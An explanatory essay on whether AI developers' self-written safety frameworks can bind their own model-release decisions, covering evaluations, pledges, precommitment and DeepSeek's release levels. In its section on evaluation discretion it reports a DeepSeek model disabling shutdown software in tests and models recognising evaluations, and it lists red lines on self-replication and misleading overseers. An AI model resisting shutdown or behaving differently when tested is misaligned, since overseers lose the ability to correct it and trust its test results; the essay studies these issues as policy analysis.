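# Can AI Companies' Own Decisions Work as Enforceable Red Lines on Model Release?

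## How AI developers decide whether to release a model

An AI developer is a company that trains an AI model and controls its first release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the best known. Usually, the developer's own employees judge whether a new model is too dangerous to release. The company picks the tests, reads the results, adds the protections it thinks the model needs and sets the release date.

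Many large developers now decide whether to release a model under a safety framework, a published policy on severe risks that the company wrote and can rewrite. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. The report adds that most such arrangements are still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have started to make some of the practices legal duties. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that the three risks they cover most often are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

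Developers have decent reasons for keeping the release decision themselves. They have the model before anyone else, they employ the people who built it, and the tests in their field keep changing. Anthropic concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot yet specify in advance, in a highly detailed way, which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. A regulator writing the same rules today would face the same difficulty with less information.

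### From the end of training to the launch

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Developers don't program the model's abilities directly, so when training ends they have to run experiments, usually called evaluations or capability tests, to find out what it can do. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, Anthropic ran uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps novices with a task. It also tested how far the model could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public biology benchmark.

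A model can score poorly because it lacks an ability or because the testers failed to bring that ability out. Developers therefore try to elicit the model's best performance, and seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include an intention to do so. However, Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy page that some evaluations in the first year of its framework lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. Bengio and colleagues describe a newer problem, which is that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

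The developer then compares the results with its capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which its framework calls for stronger safeguards or for no release. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, for instance, if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Someone has to judge whether a set of scores amounts to "meaningful" assistance, and often nobody can be sure. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automated AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models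 would meaningfully help novices develop weapons.

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as a misuse filter, restricted access or protection of the weights against theft. In October 2024 Anthropic described four layers that it was planning against misuse:

- Access controls, which match the strictness of the filters to the customer, so that a vetted partner doing safety tests can get a looser version than the general public.
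- Classifiers, separate machine-learning models that check each question, and each answer as it comes out, and allow the system to step in at once.
- Slower monitoring after the fact, in which a cheap model might scan the conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one.
- Detection of jailbreaks, the tricks by which users get round the other protections, with a procedure for patching them quickly.

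All four work only while the developer controls the computers on which the model runs.

Under Anthropic's policy, staff experts draft a risk assessment and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on the deployment plans that follow from it. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance, learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve it only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the danger that other companies' models already pose.

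At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and may recommend approval, further tests or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The company's leadership can accept or reject that advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions, according to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Management therefore normally makes the final decision at both companies.

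At launch, the developer publishes a system card describing the model, the tests it ran, the results and the safeguards. Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months, rather than with each model. These reports cover all its publicly available models, plus some that only its staff use, and the company must explain in them whether it believes the benefits justify the risks. Outsiders can check the reasoning in either document and challenge it before the next launch, but they see it too late to affect releases that have already happened.

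### Four kinds of deployment

Deployment means making a model available for use, though not necessarily to the public. For the purpose of setting limits, forms of deployment differ mainly in how far the developer can reverse them.

A company's own staff usually use a model before it is released, for example to write code or run experiments. The company can switch the model off at any time, but that may not undo the damage. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI systems that could carry out sabotage. The company expects this danger to apply in the near term mostly inside AI companies, where a model might have the opportunity to interfere with the training of later models and with the evidence about their safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, therefore covers a review conducted before internal deployment. Outsiders may not know that an internal model exists.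 If Anthropic determines that such a model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models it has already analysed publicly, it allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis.

A developer can also give access to selected customers, such as research partners or security firms. The developer knows who they are, can set terms by contract and can end any customer's access.

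A public service is open to anyone who signs up, through an app or a programming interface that lets other companies build on the model. The weights stay on computers the developer controls. If something goes wrong, the developer can tighten the filters, close accounts or withdraw the model. But it cannot retrieve answers users already have, which could include working instructions for a weapon.

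Open-weight releases are the exception to all this. The developer publishes the model's parameters for download and cannot recall them afterwards. Many people value this practice because researchers can study the model freely and firms can run it without depending on the developer. But the downloaded copies do not include the filters on the developer's servers, and a skilled user can retrain a copy to remove its refusals. Theft of the weights can have much the same result without the developer having decided to release them. Eleven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison contain measures to protect the weights.

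A company that hosts its model can start cautiously and at least partly correct a misjudgment after release, whereas a developer that releases open weights must make its last check before release.

### If-then commitments

Most safety frameworks rest on if-then promises. If a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, the developer will not take the next step until certain safeguards are in place.

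Suppose a company promises that if tests show a person with an undergraduate science degree could make a known biological weapon only with the model's help, the company will not offer the model to the public until its filters reliably block that help. While models are too weak to be useful to such a person, the promise barely constrains the company. Once a model is strong enough, the company has to finish the filters or withhold the model.

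If-then commitments are appealing partly because people who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive can still agree on what to do if one does. They also let a developer avoid paying for heavy protections years before it needs them. The difficulty is that someone must judge whether the "if" has come true and whether the "then" is good enough, and in the example, the company that wants to launch the model makes both judgments.

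The three best-known frameworks all build on this idea:

- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023 and reached version 3.4 in July 2026, pairs each threshold with the company's own plans and, separately, with more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.
- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a High threshold, which calls for sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a Critical threshold, which calls for them during development as well.
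- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, for machine-learning research and for misalignment, the problem of models that pursue goals their makers did not intend.

In May 2026, OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union, but it kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

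Fewer frameworks include a promise to stop than their if-then form would suggest. As of December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight.

### Voluntary pledges from 2023 to 2026

Developers have also made joint promises, usually at the invitation of a government. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing their systems before release, partly with the help of independent experts, and reporting publicly on what the systems could and could not do.

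The pledge that bears most directly on release is the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East agreed to at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it adequately reduced them. According to a note to the text, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguards could keep the risks below those thresholds.

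The promise is strongly worded, but it leaves the companies a good deal of discretion. They set the thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and they can go ahead if "they assess" that the remaining risk is low enough. Their approaches "may evolve in the future", so they can also revise them without breaking the pledge, provided they explain the changes in public. There is a case for allowing revisions, since many of the tests the signatories were making promises about did not yet exist, and holding a company to a bad test would not improve safety.

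Not all the companies met even the easiest commitment, which was to publish a framework. The French summit took place in February 2025. METR's December 2025 list of published frameworks includes ten of the original sixteen companies. It does not include IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.ai.

The most recent pledge is the ten Dumfries House Principles, which the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published on 4 December 2026. They came out of a meeting of AI leaders that King Charles III held in September at Dumfries House, his residence in Scotland. That same month, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the companies that helped develop the principles, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles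 for human-centred AI* (2026).

The principles are much more general than the Seoul text. Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that they call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and acknowledge "potential existential risks". The principle closest to release decisions holds that prudence at the frontier is common sense. It requires rigorous testing of capabilities that could cause serious or irreversible harm, according to *Carlos III reúne a líderes de la IA al publicarse diez principios* (2026) in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. Another principle holds those with power, including companies, accountable for it. In the newspaper's account, none of the ten principles names a threshold, a tester or a consequence for a company that falls short. The Ditchley Foundation has said that the principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory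 system.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends in part on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. The joint pledges rely on developers being willing. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to judge whether a developer's argument for safety is adequate. It also argues that a company that stops on its own may let competitors with weaker protections set the pace. Both points seem plausible, but today the company that sets a limit usually also judges whether its model has reached it and what should happen then, so it is unclear whether the limit can bind that company.

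## What a red line is and what makes it enforceable

A red line is a limit that is stated in advance and should hold even when the party it binds would gain by crossing it. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that began in 2025, describes red lines for AI as prohibitions on uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". When a company is deciding whether to release a model, the condition that the limit hold despite a possible gain matters most, because the company loses nothing by withholding a model that nobody wants.

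A red line is enforceable if someone other than the party it binds can detect a breach and penalize or stop it. A company may sincerely adopt a limit that nobody can enforce and keep to it for years, but outsiders have to trust that it is doing so.

### Thresholds, goals and habits

Many capability thresholds in safety frameworks only require the developer to do more work, such as running further tests and strengthening filters. If a model reaches one, the developer keeps its word as long as it does that work. The threshold becomes a red line if the developer also promises not to release the model until the filters pass a stated test. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* quotes a clause of this stronger kind from OpenAI's framework, under which OpenAI is to "halt further development" if a model passes the critical level for cyberattacks before the company has specified adequate safeguards.

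A goal is what a company is trying to achieve, such as making models refuse dangerous requests. A company that misses its goal has not done anything it promised not to do. A habit is something the company does regularly, such as giving outside evaluators access before each launch. Customers and governments may come to rely on the habit, but the company can drop it without breaking a promise.

### The Beijing statement and the Global Call

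The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of AI scientists, produced an early list of red lines in Beijing in March 2024. Twenty-four experts signed it, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #13*. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five lines:

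- No AI system should be able to make copies of itself, or improve itself, unless people expressly approve and help.
- None should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
- None should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- None should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
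- None should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other lines.

These lines describe what an AI system must not do. Because a model can't be fined, enforcing them requires rules about the developer's conduct, such as a ban on releasing a system that might cross them. The signatories made a start by asking governments to register models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability, and to open global markets only to countries whose rules pass an international audit. They also wanted to put the burden on developers to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* adds that developers must convince the authorities of their own country.

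The Global Call followed on 22 September 2025, during a session of the United Nations General Assembly. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, manage the campaign. More than 300 prominent people have signed the call, asking governments to agree on red lines, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The organisers endorse no particular list and leave the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. Two of their examples directly concern release. One would prohibit deploying systems that help develop weapons of mass destruction, and the other would prohibit the uncontrolled release of cyberattack agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure.

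The Call's organisers propose a treaty, national regulators that license and audit advanced systems and punish violations, and an international technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. They also argue that company frameworks have already begun to put red lines into practice. That seems right as far as the wording of the frameworks goes. But OpenAI wrote its own halt clause, decides whether a model has reached the critical level and can rewrite the clause, so the enforcement mechanisms the organisers want are still missing.

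Governments have moved slowly. In September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). In November, UN talks on weapons that select and attack targets without human control ended with an agreement to keep talking until 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Three days later, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres had asked countries for a global framework on AI risks within a year, well after the Call's deadline. So for now, any red line on release has to come from companies or national law.

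### Five conditions

In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight other members of a council on the future of AI name three properties of a good red line. It should be clear, it should forbid something obviously unacceptable, and it should apply everywhere. A limit can have all three properties and still fail to hold a company back. For that, it has to meet five conditions:

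1. Someone states the line in advance.
2. Others can verify a breach.
3. Someone other than the developer can act on the breach.
4. A breach costs the developer more than it gains.
5. The developer cannot move the line at will.

Stating the line in advance prevents a company from looking at its test scores and then choosing a definition of "dangerous" that excludes the model. The wording has to be precise, which is difficult. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a civil-society post on the OECD's AI website, suggests identifying what is definitely acceptable and definitely unacceptable, then studying cases to narrow the grey area between them. This should work fairly well for self-replication, which involves identifiable actions. It works less well for "power seeking", since a persuasive answer or an efficient use of computing power might count. Misuse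 is also hard to define. Russell and his co-authors concede that what counts as effective advice on a weapon depends on the user's intent and background knowledge.

Experts at a meeting in London in December 2025 discussed making commitments tamper-proof. As The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* describes the idea, developers would record their systems' capabilities and constraints cryptographically before deployment, so that nobody could alter the record afterwards. People could still argue about what the record means.

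Verifying a breach is harder for AI than for nuclear material. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes. A test of an AI model can show that the model has an ability, but cannot prove that it lacks one. Putting the burden of proof on the developer avoids part of this problem, because an outsider then only has to judge whether the developer's case is good enough, instead of finding a hidden ability. However, the burden may be too heavy. The same OECD post considers whether developers of today's language models could prove that their systems will stay within a red line, and concludes that "probably they cannot". A regulator who insisted on such proof might have to block models that millions of people use harmlessly, and companies could reasonably object.

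Another way around this problem is to define the red line by an act. For example, a company can promise not to release a model before an outside evaluator has approved it, and anyone can check whether it kept that promise. The evaluator then has to make the hard judgment about the model.

An outsider who finds a breach must also be able to act on it. Authorities can act before deployment, through licences and certification, or afterwards, through fines and liability. With open weights, only action before deployment can prevent the harm, because nobody can recall the copies. Rost observes that a regulator can order a shutdown without knowing how the system works internally.

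A penalty must be prompt as well as large to outweigh the gains from a breach. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025, years after the violations. A developer that replaces its models every few months could collect all of a model's revenue before a penalty that slow took effect.

The last condition concerns how a party can leave a commitment. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets any state withdraw, as North Korea did in 2003, but requires three months' notice to the other states. A company that can edit its own policy doesn't have to give even that much notice.

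### Precommitment

A company might have good reasons to want these conditions met, even though they limit its freedom. Deliberately restricting one's own later choices is called precommitment. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party can gain by giving up options, provided the other side knows about it. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has to expect a fight. Similarly, if a developer could not release an unsafe model, its rivals would have less reason to fear that it would overtake them by cutting corners, and less reason to cut corners first. A promise not to release one does little to reassure rivals who think the developer could change its mind.

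The standard example is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them and wrecking his ship. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to release him. *Ulysses Unbound* (Elster, 2000) distinguishes people's reasons for binding themselves from the devices they use. Its opening chapter, published online as *Ulysses Revisited* (2009), gives passion, changes of preference and inconsistency over time as reasons. To bind themselves, people remove options, make them more expensive, delay access to them, or avoid learning that they exist. A developer could use several of these devices, for example by giving an outside body a veto over release, signing a contract with penalties, or accepting a waiting period before any change to its policy takes effect.

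Elster once saw constitutions as a way for a society to bind itself, but came to doubt this. He quotes his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, who remarked that people in politics "never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than his old view, and notes that Ulysses also constrained his rowers by putting wax in their ears. The same applies to AI companies. A chief executive who writes a strict policy may mostly be binding successors, and a company that asks for strict laws may hope to bind its rivals. The story also casts doubt on the idea of self-binding, since the ropes held only because other people had tied them and could not hear Ulysses begging.

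In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, the one who ordered them to tie him to the mast or the one who later begs to be released. The question is harder for an AI company's staff and regulators than it was for the crew. When a developer relaxes a limit, it may have learned that the old test was useless, or it may be reacting to a competitor's launch. It will give reasons either way, so outsiders can tell the two apart only if they can see the evidence.

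Economics offers a precise account of why good intentions may not be enough. *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy* recounts that until 1977, discretion seemed at least as good as any rule, because a policymaker who saw that a policy was desirable could adopt it. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that this reasoning fails when other people act on what they expect the policymaker to do later.

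One of their examples is a flood plain on which nobody should build. If the government could commit never to build dams there, rational people would stay away. But everyone knows that once houses are there, the government's best choice will be to protect them, so people build and the government pays for the dams. Each government decision is sensible at the time, but the result is worse than a fixed rule would have produced.

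In Kydland and Prescott's two-period model, people act in the first period partly on their expectations of policy in the second. The best overall plan accounts for how the later policy influences those early actions. The loss arises because a policymaker who chooses afresh in the second period treats the early actions as settled and ignores that influence. The two approaches lead to the same policy only if the later policy doesn't affect what people do first, or if what they do first doesn't affect the outcome. Kydland and Prescott stress that the loss occurs even though the policymaker considers the whole future, because nothing makes future policymakers consider how expectations of their choices affect people today.

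Much the same could happen with a promise to withhold dangerous models. Before any such model exists, the promise may persuade governments to hold off regulating, researchers to join the company and rivals to slow down. By the time the model is ready, they have already acted, and keeping the promise mainly costs the company sales. Even a developer that judges each release on its merits, honestly and with the long term in mind, could therefore break the promise.

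Kydland and Prescott's argument works even if the policymaker knows exactly what its actions will do. AI developers, however, often don't know how dangerous a model is, and a rule they wrote two years ago may test for the wrong thing. This is a reason to give developers discretion, and it mainly affects how hard a line should be to change.

### When it pays to break or change a line

The fourth condition can be written as a simple test. A breach does not pay if

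p(F + R) > G

where p is the chance of punishment, F the fine, R the company's other losses when it is punished, such as departing customers, and G its gain from the breach. G is the extra profit from releasing now instead of waiting until the limit allows it, so it is usually less than everything the model will earn.

A hypothetical company would gain $500 million by releasing a model in breach of its limit. If punished, it would lose $200 million in addition to any fine. If the company expects a 50% chance of punishment, the fine must exceed $800 million for the expected loss to outweigh the gain. At a 10% chance, the fine must exceed $4.8 billion. At 1%, it must exceed $49.8 billion, which few legislatures would approve and few companies could pay. When a company judges its own compliance, the chance of punishment may be very low, and raising the fine is then a poor substitute for better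 detection.

The test assumes that the company cares only about average outcomes and that it suffers other losses only if it is punished. Customers might instead leave as soon as they hear of the breach, even if no one imposes a fine. If the chance of that is 80 per cent, the expected loss of custom is 160 million, and the fine only has to exceed 680 million. An authority that can halt a release reduces G. If it always stopped a forbidden launch before the first sale, the company would gain nothing from the breach and no fine would be needed to offset it.

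A company can also change the line instead of breaking it. Seeking an amendment does not pay if

A > qG′

where A is the cost of seeking the change, q the chance that whoever must consent will do so, and G′ the gain that remains after any waiting period. Suppose an outside body must consent, the chance of its consent is one in four, and the wait reduces the gain from 500 million to 200 million. Seeking the change is then worth 50 million on average, and A has to exceed that to deter the company. Now suppose the company can amend its policy alone and at once. Consent is certain, the gain stays at 500 million, and A is the cost of some drafting and a few days of bad press. The company can rewrite the limit on Monday and release the model on Tuesday, and even a fine of 10 billion for breaches won't stop it, because no breach has occurred.

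A line therefore has to pass both tests. But making every amendment difficult would also block fixes to a bad line. Ideally, q would be high for well-founded changes and low for excuses, but that requires someone who can tell them apart. The US Food and Drug Administration has a partial solution for medical devices that use AI. The maker and the regulator agree in advance on which changes the maker may make alone, and any other change requires a new review. Rost suggests a similar arrangement for AI developers' safety frameworks.

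### Can a limit bind the company that sets and judges it?

Rost compares six ways of governing AI, from sentencing software in American courts to AI companies' voluntary commitments, and rates each on six standards from political theory. He rates the voluntary commitments lowest, as "failing" on four standards, including accountability. Accountability requires that others can see what a company does, make it justify itself before a competent body and impose consequences. He calls the underlying problem "self-referential opacity", meaning the company designs the rules, runs the tests and interprets the results. In his view, more disclosure would not solve this, because there is no outside overseer to use it.

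Rost acknowledges that he did all the ratings himself and cannot tell whether the commitments score badly because the models are so capable or because the companies designed weak institutions. He also acknowledges that several companies have delayed or restricted deployments after their own tests. His comparison is therefore better evidence that outside checks are missing than that companies will break their commitments.

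To reach the stronger conclusion, that a self-made and self-judged limit cannot bind, one needs an argument along these lines:

1. At some point the developer will gain more by releasing a model than by respecting its limit.
2. When that happens, the developer will follow its gain.
3. Since the developer judges its own models, nobody else can establish a breach.
4. Nobody else can make a breach cost more than it gains.
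5. The developer can change the limit at will, and so avoid a breach altogether.

A critic of self-regulation does not need all of these. The size of the penalty hardly matters if nobody can establish a breach, and a company that can freely change its limit never has to breach it.

Restraint will probably become costly for a developer eventually. A release usually carries a small chance of great harm, most of which would fall on strangers, while the company keeps the revenue. If the harm were certain and enormous, the developer would have a good reason to hold back, since a disaster traced to its own model might ruin it. Anthropic has also raised the worry that a developer that stops alone may let less careful competitors set the pace, and a company that believes this can cross its own red line with a clear conscience.

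Executives, directors, investors and safety staff at an AI company want different things, so the company can't be treated as a single mind calculating its own gain. Some of them may regard a promise as a reason in itself to keep it. McClennen notes in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* that the standard theory of rational choice doesn't allow for this. The theory treats every rule as a mere maxim, so people must rely on precommitment and threats, which use up resources and are only partly effective. People could do better by accepting rules as real constraints.

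Companies sometimes keep a limit even when doing so puts revenue at risk. In early 2026, according to the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War, one on domestic mass surveillance and the other on fully autonomous weapons. But the refusal concerned what a customer could do with a model, so it is weak evidence of how a company would handle a release worth many times as much. Disagreement inside a company can also weaken a limit, since the people who want to keep it may lose the argument. Internal boards and committees can help by giving those people a formal say.

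Whether outsiders can establish a breach depends largely on how the promise is worded. If a company promises a report within 30 days, anyone can check whether it met the deadline. If it promises to withhold models that give "meaningful" help to novices, it can nearly always argue that the help was not meaningful. The experts at the London meeting saw an opportunity for regulators to measure how well companies follow their own frameworks, which would help with the more specific promises. For vaguer ones, a regulator would need its own access to the model and the authority to disagree with the company's interpretation.

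Damage to a company's reputation is the best reply to the claim that nobody can make a breach expensive. Businesses and governments buy from developers they trust, and a broken safety promise could cost a company far more than a typical fine. In the worked example, these losses would be enough on their own to deter a breach if they exceeded $1 billion. But they depend on customers noticing the breach, agreeing that it was one and having a more trustworthy supplier to turn to. The people at risk from misuse are often not customers, so reputation probably protects them less well than it protects the company's buyers.

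Employees can put pressure on a developer earlier, because they may know about a planned release before outsiders do. A developer that cannot quickly replace its specialists has to take a collective refusal seriously. During Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, more than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their own companies to uphold the same limits. Leaving seems to be less effective than refusing. Rost notes that when OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team in 2024 and senior safety researchers left, this triggered no accountability mechanism. Departures can also leave the company with fewer people willing to object next time.

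The hardest premise to answer is that a developer can change its limit at will. One reply is that a published revision attracts criticism, so A is not zero. *Ulysses Rebound*, a thesis on constitutional precommitment, offers another, arguing that whether someone is committed is often outside their control. If customers, staff and governments have relied on a promise, a company might not be able to escape it just by editing a web page, particularly where a law attaches fines to published promises. Without such a law, though, the company faces little beyond criticism. When Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, some observers thought it had weakened several commitments, but no outside body could object or demand a justification.

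A company's own limit can therefore restrain it when the wording is plain, the gain from crossing the limit is modest, and enough people inside care about keeping it, so it is too strong to say that such a limit cannot bind. It offers much less assurance about a valuable model whose danger is a matter of judgment, because the company can conclude that the limit doesn't apply, or change it before anyone can intervene.

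## The developer's own check on whether a model could be misused

Whether a company's limit applies to a new model depends on the company's own assessment of that model. For misuse, the company has to judge whether someone with bad intentions could use the model to do serious harm that they could not do without it. No single test settles this, so developers gather several kinds of evidence, and a few people weigh it and decide.

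### From test scores to a decision

The easiest evidence to collect comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. A task might be to spot the mistake in a laboratory protocol or find a flaw in software. A benchmark takes hours to run, and the developer can compare the score with those of earlier models and human experts. However, a model that answers questions about pathogens correctly may still be little use to someone doing the lab work. Benchmarks also saturate, which means that once models get nearly every answer right, the score no longer shows which is stronger.

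In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker. A virologist might spend several days trying to get usable advice out of the model, or a security engineer might have it try to break into a copy of a company's network. Red-teamers can follow up a surprising answer, so they find problems that nobody thought to put in a benchmark. But their findings depend on their skill and how much time they have, and two teams can reach different conclusions about the same model.

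Uplift trials come closest to testing whether a model could be misused. The developer recruits people without specialist training and randomly assigns them to two groups, one with the model and the internet, the other with the internet alone. Both groups attempt the same task, usually a harmless stand-in for one step in making a weapon. The difference between their success rates is the model's uplift. These trials can take weeks or months. No ethical trial can include every step in making a weapon, so someone has to extrapolate from the steps that were tested.

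These results often conflict. A model may beat experts on a benchmark while the red-teamers are unimpressed and the trial is too small to be conclusive. Managers then have to judge the evidence as a whole, with no accepted formula for combining it.

### Where discretion enters

The choice of tests can greatly change the result. Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, ran 34 evaluations on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. When the model was warned of an imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. That figure fell to 2% when Fangcun explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown. A developer that ran only the second version could publish a number that was accurate but falsely reassuring. The shutdown tests measured obedience, but wording also affects misuse tests,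 since a model may refuse a blunt request and then help a user who claims to be a safety researcher.

A developer can also depart from the tests it promised. In a 2024 review of its first year under its own policy, Anthropic reported that it had replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for measuring a model's autonomy, although on one reading it should have amended the policy first. In another area, its tests were not designed to establish a safety buffer the policy mentioned, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic said it had no technique that could predict such a buffer with confidence, so it relied on observation and "rough predictions". It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

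It is harder for outsiders to see how much effort testers put into drawing out a model's abilities, which is called elicitation. After a week of failed attempts, a team can conclude that the model lacks an ability, or it can ask for another week. Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline because its teams were still refining their methods. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". Rushed testing tends to make a model look less capable than it is, which is also the result that lets a launch go ahead.

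The developer also has discretion when the results are unclear. Suppose an uplift trial has 20 novices in each group, and six succeed with the model against three without it. The model seems to double the success rate, but if it made no difference and nine of the 40 were going to succeed anyway, chance alone would put six or more of them in the model group almost a quarter of the time. One manager could report that success doubled and another that the trial found no statistically significant effect, and both would be right. A larger trial would help, but it would delay the launch.

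### Showing danger and ruling it out

A single successful attempt at misuse can show that a model is dangerous, but no test can prove that it is safe. If testers make 300 independent attempts to misuse a model and all of them fail, they can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 1%. (This upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of attempts.) If 10,000 people each tried once to misuse the model, a 1% success rate would mean about 100 successes. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the testers would need about three million failed attempts.

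Even this assumes that the testers are as inventive as real attackers and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. The second assumption looks doubtful. According to The Straits Times, Fangcun cautioned that the DeepSeek model often appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated, and so might behave differently in normal use.

A safety framework therefore needs a rule for inconclusive tests. A limit that applies only once testers have shown that a model is dangerous would allow the release of every doubtful model, while requiring proof of safety could hold back many harmless ones. DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI all faced this problem in 2026.

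### DeepSeek's levels and its safety margin

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so it cannot correct a mistaken judgement by withdrawing them. On 3 December 2026 it posted a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), a detailed account on the technology site Zhidongxi, DeepSeek's evaluators first ask what a model can do, then whether it is inclined to do it, and finally whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

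The company then compares the model with those already available. It does this separately for each risk area, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains, and assigns one of three levels:

- **L1:** The model is weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish the weights after the usual safety assessment.
- **L2:** The model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the leading models that companies keep on their own servers. DeepSeek has to carry out a red-line analysis, apply its safeguards strictly and consider releasing the model in stages.
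- **L3:** The model matches or beats those leading models. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless the red-line analysis shows a safety margin, which the company records internally.

An internal ethics committee must approve the release of weights at L2 and L3, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026).

In the red-line analysis, DeepSeek estimates how far the remaining risk is from an outcome it considers unacceptable. It based its five red lines on a framework by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article on the news site Guancha (观察者网). Each line specifies a deployment setting, a threat source and the capabilities that would make the harm possible. For each harm, staff also record its severity, its likelihood, the uncertainty in these estimates, and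 how much the release would add to the risk, both by itself and cumulatively.

Parts of this are quite strict. DeepSeek has to test any model it plans to publish with its own service's filters switched off, as they would be for anyone who downloads the weights. At L3, the weights stay private unless the company can show a margin. If it can't, it could delay the release, substitute a different version or restrict some of the model's abilities, Inc. Russia reports. It could also still offer the model through its website and API, which it assesses separately.

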